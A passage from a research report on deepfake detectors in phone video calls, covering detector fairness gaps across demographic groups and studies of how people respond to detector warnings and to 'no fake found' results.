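| Unfamiliar fakes, after | 60.2% | 36.0% | 40.5 | 46.1 |

On familiar fakes, the correction doesn't reduce accuracy and helps all 14 groups, but the gaps hardly shrink. With Xception, the calibration error fell by 73%, yet the gap in false positive rates grew slightly, from 5.3 to 6.3 points. According to the paper's summary, its methods consistently reduce such gaps, but its tables don't support this. A simpler method in the paper, which sets a separate threshold for each known group, lowered MobileNetV3-Small's accuracy to 91.9% and widened the gap in false positive rates to 15.9 points.

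The gaps on unfamiliar fakes are alarming but uncertain, because FaceForensics++ has only 1,000 genuine videos and a test that uses part of them has few people in each of 14 groups. The AUC rose only from 52.4% to 54.9%, so most of the gain in accuracy probably comes from a better threshold, not from recognizing fakes better. Small gaps can also mislead. When Brown and Russell retrained MobileNetV3-Small with a method that gives more weight to difficult examples, the gap in fakes caught fell to 4.5 points, but the AUC was 50.8%, so the detector treated people more equally because it could barely tell fakes from genuine faces.

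The correction network itself would add little computation on a phone, since it has only about 74,000 weights. But it needs ArcFace, which is usually much larger than MobileNetV3-Small. ArcFace also produces a recognition template of the caller, which would weaken the legal argument that the detector doesn't process biometric data.

### How people respond to a warning

A true alarm protects users only if they act on it. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on deepfake warnings in live video calls. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) calls for controlled experiments on whether detector results and displays of uncertainty help people. The available evidence comes from recorded videos, still pictures and phone calls.

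People use a detector's advice, including when it is wrong. In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge whether short videos were fake, then showed them a detector's estimate and let them change their answers. Paid participants were right on 66% of the videos and the detector on 80%. People and the detector together were more accurate than either alone, but a wrong estimate often made people's answers worse. The participants knew that half of the videos were fake. Fakes would be much rarer in calls on a phone, so nearly every alarm would be wrong.

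People may be especially reluctant to accept an accusation from an AI. In a lie-detection study, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants who saw the verdicts of a model with 90% accuracy were right only 76% of the time because they overruled it too often. A warning that a caller's face is fake is a similar accusation, and the user can't easily verify it. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* found that a warning doesn't help people see the flaws in a video for themselves, so they have to trust whoever issued it.

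*I used to live in Florida* (Munyaka, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), the closest experiment to a live video call, found no clear sign that repeated false alarms make people ignore true ones. For two weeks, 27 people received mock phone calls through an app. After each call they answered or declined, the app told them whether it had been spam. They answered 13% of calls marked "potential spam", a warning that was wrong half the time, and 9% of calls with a spam warning that was always right. The difference was not statistically significant, though a study this small could easily miss a real effect. The result also may not apply to video calls, because interrupting a conversation with one's boss is harder than declining a call from a stranger.

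False alarms could also make people doubt genuine callers. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) reports that listeners recognise fake voices about as well as they did in 2021, but that their accuracy on genuine voices has fallen by 8.6 percentage points.

In the three experiments of *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, a video of a fake confession influenced participants' view of the person's guilt even when they had been warned that it was fake and believed the warning. Describing a caller as suspicious may therefore not be enough, and a phone should also tell the user what to do, such as ending the call and ringing a saved number.

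### When the phone finds nothing

A message that the phone has found no fake can also mislead. If 1 in 100 checked calls is fake and the detector catches 90% of fakes, this message lowers the chance that a call is fake from 1% to 0.1%. If the fakes come from a new tool and the detector misses half of them, the chance falls only to 0.5%. The user can't tell which case applies. In Groh and colleagues' experiment, the detector gave a fake video of Kim Jong-un only a 2% chance of being fake.

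People seem more likely to accept a detector's verdict that a face is real than its verdict that a face is synthetic. In *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 390 people judged pictures of faces with the help of a fictitious detector that was wrong half the time. Depending on what the researchers had told them, they agreed with 67% to 74% of its "real" verdicts and 53% to 63% of its "synthetic" verdicts. No group judged the faces without help, so some of the difference may reflect a general tendency to believe that faces are real.

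Telling users the false positive rate can add to the problem. Participants who had not read about the harm deepfakes cause agreed more with "real" verdicts when the stated rate was 30% than when it was 3%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people expected a detector that raises more false alarms to miss fewer deepfakes. But a detector can raise many false alarms and still miss many deepfakes.

The absence of a warning can also reassure people. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed news posts to 1,354 people, some of whom saw labels on AI-generated pictures. The labels made people slightly better at rejecting false claims with AI-generated pictures, but more likely to believe false claims with ordinary photographs.

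A fraudster can exploit this mistake of trusting a caller's story because the picture is real. In the North Korean webcam scheme, the victim might take a correct "no fake found" result as a reason to install the malware. Honor's message that there is no risk of a face swap overstates what a detector can establish. "No signs of a face swap found in this check" would be more accurate, and the phone could add that the check doesn't confirm who is calling.
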